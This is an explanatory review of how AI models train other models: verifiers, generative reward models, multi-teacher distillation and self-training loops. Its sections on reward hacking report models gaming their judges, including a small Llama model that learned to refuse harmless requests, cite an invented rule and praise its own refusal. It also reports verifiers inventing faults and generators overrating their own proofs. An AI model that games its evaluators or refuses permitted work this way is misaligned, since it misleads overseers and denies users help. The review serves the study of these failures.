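For open-ended work, the judge often follows a rubric, a weighted list of criteria like DRACO's marking schemes. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, the score is the weighted share of criteria the judge considers met.

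### Constitutional AI and its successors

AI feedback first improved models' behaviour rather than their abilities. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised its own answers using a written principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained it on the rewrites. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The model could presumably identify harmful answers before this training, which made it use that ability in its own answers.

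In 2023, researchers at Google used AI feedback to train models to summarise text and hold conversations. The training improved the models' preference scores, which measure how often people or other judges choose a model's output. People liked the results about as much as those of models trained on human preferences.

In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University had a version of Llama 2 70B both write answers and judge them, a method they called self-rewarding. Each round trained the model on its own preferences, and the improved model judged the next round. Over three rounds, its AlpacaEval scores rose and it became a better judge. But its answers also grew longer, and model graders such as AlpacaEval's tend to score longer answers higher. The gains in maths and reasoning were small. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another limit of such feedback,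 which usually indicates whether an answer is good but doesn't specify the standards that the task sets.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to judge proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used AI feedback to improve a model's ability to write mathematical proofs. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work well for this, because many proofs have no final answer and a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

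They began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had another DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier then learned to read a proof, describe its faults and predict the mathematicians' score. Where s is their score and s′ is the verifier's, its reward was

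1 − |s′ − s|

as long as it used the required format. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5, the verifier earned 1 for predicting 0.5 and 0.5 for predicting a perfect score.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training data by scoring some of the verifier's analyses. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it may reflect analyses that earn higher scores from the meta-verifier without being better.

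The generator, which writes the proofs, had a similar weakness. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding both the proof and the self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment is 1 − |s′ − s| again, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. Here s′ is the generator's score for its own proof and s is the verifier's. If the format is right and the meta-verifier finds nothing to object to, the rewards are:

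| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that a proof is worthless and nothing for claiming that the same proof is perfect. Since merely admitting faults earns so little, the generator does best by finding and fixing them before it finishes.

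In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier, then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The generator and the verifier were therefore versions of one model, and the verifier's useful knowledge came from its training in judging rather than from another developer's data.

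As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Labelling these by hand is slow, so the researchers automated it:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times. The analysis counts only if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

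This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give a figure.

Repeated checking, like repeated attempts at a hard problem, makes at least one success more likely. A verifier that detects a fault only 10% of the time will almost certainly detect it at least once in 64 independent analyses. But if the verifier can't detect the fault at all, more analyses won't help, and the faulty proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

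### The contest results and the outside help

The finished model solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates and made only minor errors on the other. It scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's grading of its own work. But the problems were public before DeepSeek released the model in November 2025, and solutions to some of them may have been in its training data.

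The scores also depended on a lot of inference compute. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired the 64 best proofs with eight analyses each and wrote a new proof from every pair, repeating this up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. If it also analysed every new proof 64 times, a hard problem could take about 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses. The results don't include the same search using the model from before this training, so it is unknown how many of the points came from the feedback loop.

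Shao and colleagues also report that their model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one attempt at each problem. This is weaker evidence, because the final verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier.

People wrote the contest problems and marking rules for the loop, and mathematicians scored both proofs and analyses in the early rounds. The loop started from DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with hundreds of billions of weights that had already been trained in mathematics and code. AI feedback took over a growing share of the experts' work in this case, but it relied on scale rather than replacing it.

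### Training the critic alongside the model

Shao and colleagues kept retraining their verifier because a fixed verifier can fall behind the model it trains. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the generator improved, and that the final results were worse on all five tests than when both models kept learning.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in March with a small model that learned to write programs and to compare pairs of them. One version of the model compared programs it had just written, while the other compared programs from a fixed set that the original model had written before training began. The first version did better on all three sets of programming problems.

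Learning to judge also made the model a better programmer. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight attempts per problem to write programs, while the joint version used four to write and four to judge. The joint version still solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first try. However, the rewards for both tasks came from running the programs on tests, so this isn't quite AI feedback.

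Even with that outside check, Singh and colleagues had to prevent two ways the model could earn rewards without learning anything. It could give every program a middling score, which is never very wrong, so they rewarded a score only if it was within 0.2 of the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. It could also write empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong, so they used only pairs in which at least one program was correct.

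In writing and research, a critic has no tests to rely on. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (August 2026) trained a critic to help one particular writer model. Both were copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The critic wrote four criticisms of the same draft, and the writer revised the draft once for each. A much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each criticism on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The researchers used these scores to train the critic, then used DPO to train the writer to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts.

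These are the writer's scores on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, after training with different critics:

| Critic | Writer's score |
|---|---|
| None (writer before training) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 75.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained once | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained as the writer improved | 76.72 |

The 8B critic beat one with 15 times as many weights, but by only 0.55 points, and the untrained 120B critic had already produced most of the gain. People saw a clearer difference in blind comparisons on 49 prompts, preferring the writer trained with the 8B critic 35 times and the one trained with the 120B critic seven times. They also preferred the version with the retrained critic to the one whose critic was trained only once, by 36 to 5.

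The content of the criticism mattered. In a test where the writer wasn't trained, revising a draft without criticism raised its score by 0.97 points, revising it with criticism of a different draft raised it by 0.55, and revising it with criticism of the actual draft raised it by 2.78. In the debates in *PACE*, by contrast, messages about the wrong question helped almost as much as real ones. A critic that has learned what its reader can use may help more than a copy that only shows its own answer.

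The small critic still depended on a large model's judgement, because the 120B model supplied every reward that trained it. Kim and colleagues also didn't train the 120B model as a critic, which might have made it the better critic again. But they do show that size alone is a poor guide to how much a critic helps. In a separate test with untrained critics, larger ones wrote criticisms that looked better but helped the same writer hardly any more. And when they trained critics for three different writers, the one trained for the 8B writer helped that writer most.

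### Generative reward models

The traditional judge in reinforcement learning is a reward model that outputs a single number for each answer. Several developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that reason about an answer in words before scoring it.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using traditional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model judges its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek says this produces reliable scores with very few human labels, but doesn't report how much it improved on the older method.

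Other developers use a separate model as the judge or combine several kinds of judge. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia used a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, traditional reward models and generative reward models.

Reasoning judges need a lot of compute. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long as training with individual scores. Even with individual scores, running a reasoning judge took as many machines as training the model.

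Written reasons also don't guarantee a sound verdict. A judge choosing between two answers can guess right half the time, and rewarding the right choice reinforces whatever reasons it gave. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a common mistake in training such judges. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was one way to correct it.

### When a more accurate judge teaches worse

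Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people or with a stronger model on a fixed set of answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason before answering with ones that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately trained a better writer.

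A fixed test can't show how a judge will treat answers that training hasn't produced yet. In one comparison, a writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a chess-style rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while a writer trained by a version of the same judge without reasoning reached 961. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the writer they trained, which counts in favour of scale.

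Liu and colleagues found the opposite about reasoning. Models trained by judges that answered immediately all learned to exploit those judges, while models trained by reasoning judges were rated highly by a stronger reference judge. The disagreement may arise because each study used a single model as its reference, and in both studies the judges that most resembled the reference did best. Raychev and colleagues' reference answered immediately, as did their best judges. Liu and colleagues' reference reasoned first, and their reasoning judges did well only after learning to imitate its reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues tried a different reference judge, the results were inconclusive.

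### How models learn to exploit a judge

Judges have preferences that have little to do with quality. Models tend to accept their own wrong solutions too readily. Goel and colleagues, who found that the best models make similar mistakes, also found that judges favour models that resemble them. Training magnifies such preferences. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, each comparison has little effect, but thousands of them push the model towards longer answers. GLM-5's developers observed that models trained only on model-written answers drift towards wordy, formulaic text.

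Responses can also get longer without misleading the judge. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses quickly became longer under a generative reward model, but most of the added length was in the reasoning, which the judge was not given. The longer reasoning did require more compute.

The more serious problem is that models can learn to write answers that score highly without being good. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models trained by non-reasoning judges earned near-perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. Using larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it.

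The reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a small Llama model had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and add a note praising its refusal. The reference judge scored these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 also scored them highly. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular test, the model scored 89.6%, more than Gemini 2.5. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved. But OpenAI made both judges, and one from another developer might have detected the trick.

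Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward the wrong answers if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on medical questions. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but judges of the same kind preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

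Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that researchers can predict which flaw a model will exploit first. Their judges compared maths answers with a reference answer, and some of them accepted certain empty or meaningless responses. A model can learn such a trick only if it happens to produce the response and the judge then accepts it. The expected number of rewards per training step is

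(responses per step) × (how often the model produces the trick) × (how often the judge accepts it)

With 256 responses per step, a trick that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that the model produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about one, so the model will probably find the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second. In all 12 main runs in which a model exploited its judge, it began with the trick that had the highest expected reward. The trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of those runs.

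Models exploited their judges only on hard problems. The starting model solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. If a judge accepts a trick 60% of the time, the trick earns reward much more often than an honest attempt on a hard problem, but less often on an easy one. This is awkward for AI feedback, because developers most want models to improve on hard problems.

However, the researchers had deliberately trained these models to produce the tricks occasionally. The original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. In control runs without this preparation, no model exploited its judge within 300 training steps. That may be too few steps to rule out exploitation, since the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments took 700 to 1,000 steps to find their strategy.

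*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates errors in the reward. This is compatible with the other results if the errors are random. A judge that passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones still gives right answers more reward on average, so random mistakes mostly slow learning down. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular pattern, the model can learn to produce that pattern.

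### Remedies

Excess length has the simplest fix. Nvidia's method for Nemotron gives the shorter responses in each group a small bonus and the longer ones a matching penalty. It gives an extra bonus for brevity only to high-quality answers, so that the model doesn't learn to write short, bad ones. GLM-5's developers added answers by human experts as examples of good style.

Other remedies make it harder for a model to score well without answering well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that a model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each training example, and the judge learns from the median score, which reduces the effect of any one model's error. Combining scores is probably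 the best use of different models in this kind of training, but a median can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

Researchers can also choose a judge by how well it detects the errors it is worst at detecting, instead of by its average accuracy. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged good answers in one way at a time, for example by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim. They then chose the verifier that did best on the type of damage it detected worst. They used it to guide revisions without changing any model's weights, and a grader preferred the results to direct answers from the same 8B model 59% of the time. Nobody has shown that choosing a judge this way also prevents exploitation in training, where the model has far more chances to find a flaw in the judge.

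Developers can watch for exploitation during training by having a stronger judge from another model family grade some of the answers and checking whether the gap between its scores and the training judge's grows. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so that researchers can see exactly when a model begins to exploit them. They are also testing an agent that looks for that moment in training logs.

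Fixing a flaw in a judge may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick in each of four runs, the model found another every time. Models exploited all but one of their four main judges. The exception was the smallest, with half a billion weights. Its developers had built it specifically to compare answers with a reference, and it accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems. However, a judge of essays or research plans has no reference answer to use.

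## Merging separately trained specialists into one model

A judge usually gives a whole answer one score, but a teacher model can score every token. Many developers now use such teachers to combine the abilities of several specialist models in one. They train the specialists separately from the same starting model, then have them all teach a single student. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models made this way.

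### How several teachers train one student

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights:

1. The developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a broad set of examples.
2. Copies of this model each go through reinforcement learning in one field, such as maths or software engineering, and become the specialists.
3. Another copy of the model from step 1 becomes the student and answers prompts from every field.
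4. The specialist for that field reads the student's answer and reports how probable it would have made the possible tokens at each point.
5. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The last three steps repeat. Separate training lets each field have its own reward. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from Motif Technologies, describes a specialist that earned 1 point for a right answer, about a third of a point for admitting that it didn't know, and nothing for a wrong answer. That reward would not suit a model learning to repair software.

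The quantity that training reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the divergence at one point in the text is

D = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that the student has just written "2" while counting emeralds in the chest problem. The next token should be "x", while "(" would begin the mistaken 2(x − 35). The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

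D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51

If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. If the student goes past the teacher, to 0.99 and 0.01, D rises to 0.07. The objective therefore penalizes a student for being more certain than its teacher, even when the teacher is right.

### Why the student writes its own text

The older method trains the student to copy texts the teachers have written, which doesn't teach it to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also scores what the student writes after a mistake.

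But the teacher may be a poor guide there, because it would not have written the text it is scoring. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes two remedies. The student first trains on text the teachers wrote, so that it starts closer to them. Later, the system compares the student's and teacher's lists of most probable tokens at each point. It gives the teacher's scores less weight when the lists overlap little, and ignores the rest of the attempt if the overlap stays low.

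The practice varies considerably among four models released in 2026: Motif 3, KAT-Coder-V2.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2. The Korean company Upstage describes the last, a model with 250 billion weights, in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Teachers | Some of their fields | Distinctive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | more than ten | maths, programming | replaces reinforcement learning on all fields at once |
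| Solar Open 2 | twelve | search, office work, safety | matches the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, with no other reward |
| Motif 3 | seven | tool use, professional work, chat | scores only the token that the student wrote |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | five | software engineering, web coding | copies teachers' texts first |

Scoring only the written token takes fewer computing resources but gives a noisier signal. In the example, the student would get a signal of +0.59 for writing "x" and −1.61 for writing "(". The average is −0.51, the full divergence with its sign reversed, but each attempt gives only one of the two values. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that such noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

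Upstage deliberately left out a reward for correct results, giving up the possibility that the student could surpass its teachers. Without that reward, the student needs to write only one answer per prompt instead of a group of answers to compare, so each training step can cover more prompts.

### How much the student recovers

Researchers measure success by the recovery rate, the student's gain as a share of the specialists' gains over the same starting model. At 100%, the student matches the specialists on average. Ma and colleagues reported 93.7% for three specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering.

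Later studies found that the same basic method can recover much less. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) recovered 35.6% with a model of 3 billion weights. Instruction following suffered most. It made up 20.3% of the prompts, but its answers were so short that they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from. Recovery rose to 83.4% when the researchers balanced the tokens between fields, gave more weight to fields where the student was furthest behind, and kept the student's probabilities up to date during training.

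How much of a specialist's skill the student recovers also depends on how the specialist was trained, as *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found with five specialists. The student scored 74.3% on finance, close to the 75.0% of a specialist trained by reinforcement learning. On tool use, the student improved only from 5.3% to 7.9%, while the specialist, which had learned from examples, scored 66.7%. Learning from examples may have moved that specialist further from the starting model, so that the student seldom reached the situations where the specialist's skill would show.

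The researchers improved this by changing the student's weights directly. Every 25 updates, they checked recovery in each field. If it was 60% or less, they took the difference between that field's specialist and the starting model, and added 30% of it to the student's weights. Average recovery rose from 42.8% to 86.9%, and the student scored 69.3% on tool use, slightly above its teacher.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested six specialists that had each undergone long, separate training. Basic distillation recovered 30.0% of their gains, and the paper's full recipe recovered 97.0%. The specialists scored only 3.6 points above the starting model on average, so the difference between the two methods is 2.4 points on the tests.

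Students sometimes outperform their teachers, but not by much. MiMo-V2-Flash beat the specialist in the relevant field on five of seven tests, by less than one point on four of them and by 1.8 points on the fifth. Liang and colleagues' student beat its perception teacher by 1.3 points. Training in one field may help a little in another, which would explain how a student can outperform a teacher it is learning to imitate.

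It is easier for a student to be better overall than any single teacher. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined five specialists in image tasks into one student. The student averaged 69.8 across the five fields, while the best all-round specialist averaged 68.4. Using the best specialist for each field would have averaged 70.9.

### Cheaper ways to combine specialists

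Weight merging needs no further training. Each specialist started from the same weights, so a developer can work out how far training moved every weight and add up the movements:

merged weight = starting weight + Σ c × (specialist's weight − starting weight)

where c sets each specialist's share. If a weight starts at 0.50, the maths specialist has 0.56 and the coding specialist 0.48, then a share of one half each gives 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.52. The calculation takes minutes on ordinary processors, although finding good shares takes testing.

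These are the recovery rates from the studies that allow a comparison:

| Study | Basic distillation | Best distillation recipe | Best weight merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 93.7% | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | 35.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| Chang and colleagues | 66% | 91% | 81% |
| Liang and colleagues | 30.0% | 97.0% | 42.3% |

(The figures for Chang and colleagues follow from their average scores, and the studies calculate recovery in slightly different ways.)

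In three of the four studies, merging did better than basic distillation. A merged model is also a good starting point for distillation. Chang and colleagues' simplest merge, which gave each specialist an equal share, scored as well before any training as the original model did after 200 distillation updates. Training the merged model for 50 updates closed two thirds of the remaining gap. Both Chang's and Liang's teams got their best results from recipes that begin with a merge, so part of distillation's lead in the table is due to merging.

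Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to on-policy distillation in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They compared it with copying the teachers' successful texts and with two methods in between, tuning each separately. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation took 15 to 23 times as much GPU time as copying. Weight merging recovered about 99% with the 8-billion-weight model, the largest they tested, and less with smaller ones.

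Xie and colleagues also revisited four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had won. On-policy distillation's lead shrank in every case once copying used only the teachers' successful attempts and its own learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The learning rate alone could change copying's score by 11 points. With the 8-billion-weight model, on-policy distillation kept one advantage, on tests outside the specialists' fields. Copying lowered scores on these tests by 3.0 points in one setting and 2.0 in the other, while on-policy distillation lowered them by 0.8 and raised them by 0.6, respectively.

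Copying recovered only 10.7% in Liang and colleagues' test, which seems to contradict this. They suggest that copying and merging work when specialists stay close to the starting model, as they usually do after reinforcement learning alone, and fail when longer training moves them further from it. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this for merging. For small changes in the weights, distillation optimizes approximately the same objective as a merge that gives more influence to the weights that affect predictions most. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow.

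The 10.7% may be too low, however, because Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate for copying as for their own on-policy method. Xie and colleagues found that copying works best with a rate about five times higher. It is still unclear how well copying with a tuned learning rate would do with specialists like Liang's.

### What the specialists owe to scale

This method's clearest benefit is that a developer can run one model instead of many. In Gao and colleagues' test, the starting model scored 25.7, the three specialists scored 32.4 when the right one answered every question, and the single student scored 31.2. The student therefore came close to perfect routing, and using it saves money because nobody has to store all the specialists or choose among them. But the student is as large as each of its teachers, so the result doesn't show that small models can replace a large one.

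The specialists also share the same knowledge from pre-training. Before any specialist training, the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, with 284 billion weights, correctly answered 30.1% of the questions in a test of simple facts, while the larger version, with 1.6 trillion, answered 55.2%. Specialists made from the smaller version all start without many of those facts, and practice at maths or programming won't supply them.

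The specialists' gains come mostly from reinforcement learning and new examples, and distillation then moves them into one model. Dividing the work among specialists may not be necessary. When Xie and colleagues trained one 8-billion-weight model on all the fields at once, it matched the specialists, with recovery rates of 102% and 100%. The same approach recovered 88% in Ma and colleagues' test and 49% in Gao and colleagues', so it is less dependable. Separate specialists also let teams work in parallel, and a failed run in one field doesn't disturb the others.

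Specialist training can still make up for size on chosen tasks. On Upstage's own test of Korean office work, Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and DeepSeek-V4, which has more than six times as many weights, scored 86.9. Upstage had trained Solar Open 2 for this kind of work, including with Korean office tasks, and its previous model scored 3.4. But this result came from targeted training, which a developer could also give to a larger model.

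### Learning from a competitor's model

A teacher can also be another company's stronger model. Token-by-token training is harder in this case, because the student's developer usually sees only the teacher's finished text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a method for this situation, in which the teacher writes a brief solution and then expands it. The method uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers without access to their weights, token probabilities or hidden reasoning.

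The US and Chinese governments now disagree over such distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

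An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

DeepSeek's results show that other factors could matter a great deal. Before post-training, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests with less than half as many weights, which DeepSeek credits to better design, data and training methods. This doesn't rule out help from American models, since pre-training data can include text that other models wrote. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs.

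Even if the US official is right, distillation would explain only how a follower catches up with a leader. Suppose the leader's model scores 70 and the follower's 50, and distillation closes 80% of the gap. The follower reaches 66 without paying for the leader's experiments and training. If the leader's next model scores 80, the follower can repeat the process and reach about 77. If the leader stops improving, further copying can bring the follower close to 70, but the follower needs another source of improvement, such as reinforcement learning with outside checks, to go beyond that.

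The leader needs such a source from the start, because it has no stronger model to copy. It can combine the skills of its own specialists by using them as teachers, but it has to train them first. For the follower, distillation replaces much of the spending on scale, but only because another company has already paid for that scale.

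## Whether training loops among models keep improving

Without more scale or a stronger teacher, a leading developer's models would have to train repeatedly on their own output to keep improving. DeepSeek's proof-writing loop did this in part, but mathematicians scored its early proofs. Other groups have tried to train models without human involvement, but most of their loops stopped improving within a few rounds.

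### Training generators and critics separately

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, reported one of the more hopeful results. They made six copies of a small model. Three were generators, which wrote first answers, and three were critics, which here means that they read the other answers and wrote better ones. Each round of training had five steps:

1. Each generator answers every training problem.
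2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer. A majority vote on the revised answers then serves as the answer key.
3. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match the vote.
4. Each critic trains on debates that ended at the vote's answer. In some of these the first answer was different, so the critic practises correcting mistakes. In the others it was the same, so the critic practises keeping a good answer.
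5. The trained copies replace the old ones.

In the chest problem, if two of the three revised answers are 595, a generator that wrote 595 at the start trains on that original solution. If two of the three are 225, the models train on 225, because nothing in the loop checks the vote.

Each copy trains on different text, so the copies grow apart and their answers stay varied. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, using the three easiest of its five levels:

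| System | Phi-3 (4 billion weights) | Mistral (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, untrained | 45.6% | 16.6% |
| Debate, untrained | 53.4% | 18.2% |
| Generators and critics, one round | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Generators and critics, five rounds | 66.0% | 28.2% |

When Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on the debates' results instead, it peaked after one round and then got worse.

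The five-round scores come from a whole debate, so using the system still means running several models for each question. A Phi-3 model trained for one round scored 50.2% when answering alone, less than a debate among models without this training. The experiment used only 500 training problems and 500 test problems. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the rise between rounds one and five is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Five rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

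In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on the results of debates, so that it needs only one call per question. They rewarded the model mainly for matching the answer the debate settled on. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the school maths test, six models gained 8.9 points on average and did slightly better than the three-agent debates. But nearly all of the gain came in the first round of training, and models with fewer than 3 billion weights lost accuracy after the second. Making sampling less random recovered up to 76% of that loss.

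### The sharpening argument

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these early peaks. It studies reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the model itself, for instance from a vote among its own attempts, and argues that all such rewards "sharpen" the model, making it more certain of the answers it already favours.

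Suppose that an answer earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise, and that training also penalises the model for moving too far from its current state. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the model that scores best under these rules gives it the probability

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on the strength of the penalty. This multiplies the answer's odds by k. If k is 2 and p starts at 40%, repeated rounds raise it to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%, and after ten rounds it is 99.9%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

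Sharpening can still be valuable. Suppose the correct answer is 595, and a model gives it in 40% of attempts and scatters the rest among many wrong answers. Training can make the model answer 595 almost every time, so one attempt becomes about as accurate as a vote among many. But if the most common answer is a wrong one, such as 225, training makes 595 rarer until the model stops producing it, and then even a perfect verifier can't select it. On this argument, the loop can't do better on its training questions than a vote among a very large number of attempts.

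The limit is less strict in practice than this suggests. The formula treats every question separately, although one set of weights answers them all. He and colleagues trained a small model on single problems where the answers it rewarded most were usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The formula also assumes a plain vote. A debate can change the majority answer from 225 to 595, and training on that result then teaches the model an answer it seldom gave alone. This may partly explain why Subramaniam and colleagues' models kept improving. However, neither effect can supply a fact, such as who designed the treehouses at Longwood Gardens, if it was missing from all the models' training data.

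### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested the argument by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the answers hidden. For a while, rewarding agreement with the majority answer among the model's own attempts worked as well as rewarding the true answers. Then the attempts agreed with one another more and more while the model's accuracy fell.

Nearly every training run eventually got worse, across five kinds of reward derived from the model itself and a range of values for four training settings. With the most stable settings found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps (updates to the weights), or roughly four passes through the problems.

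Rewarding the probability of the whole answer taught the model to write answers that were too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token taught it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was based on voting.

To see whether training corrected any mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases it only became more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

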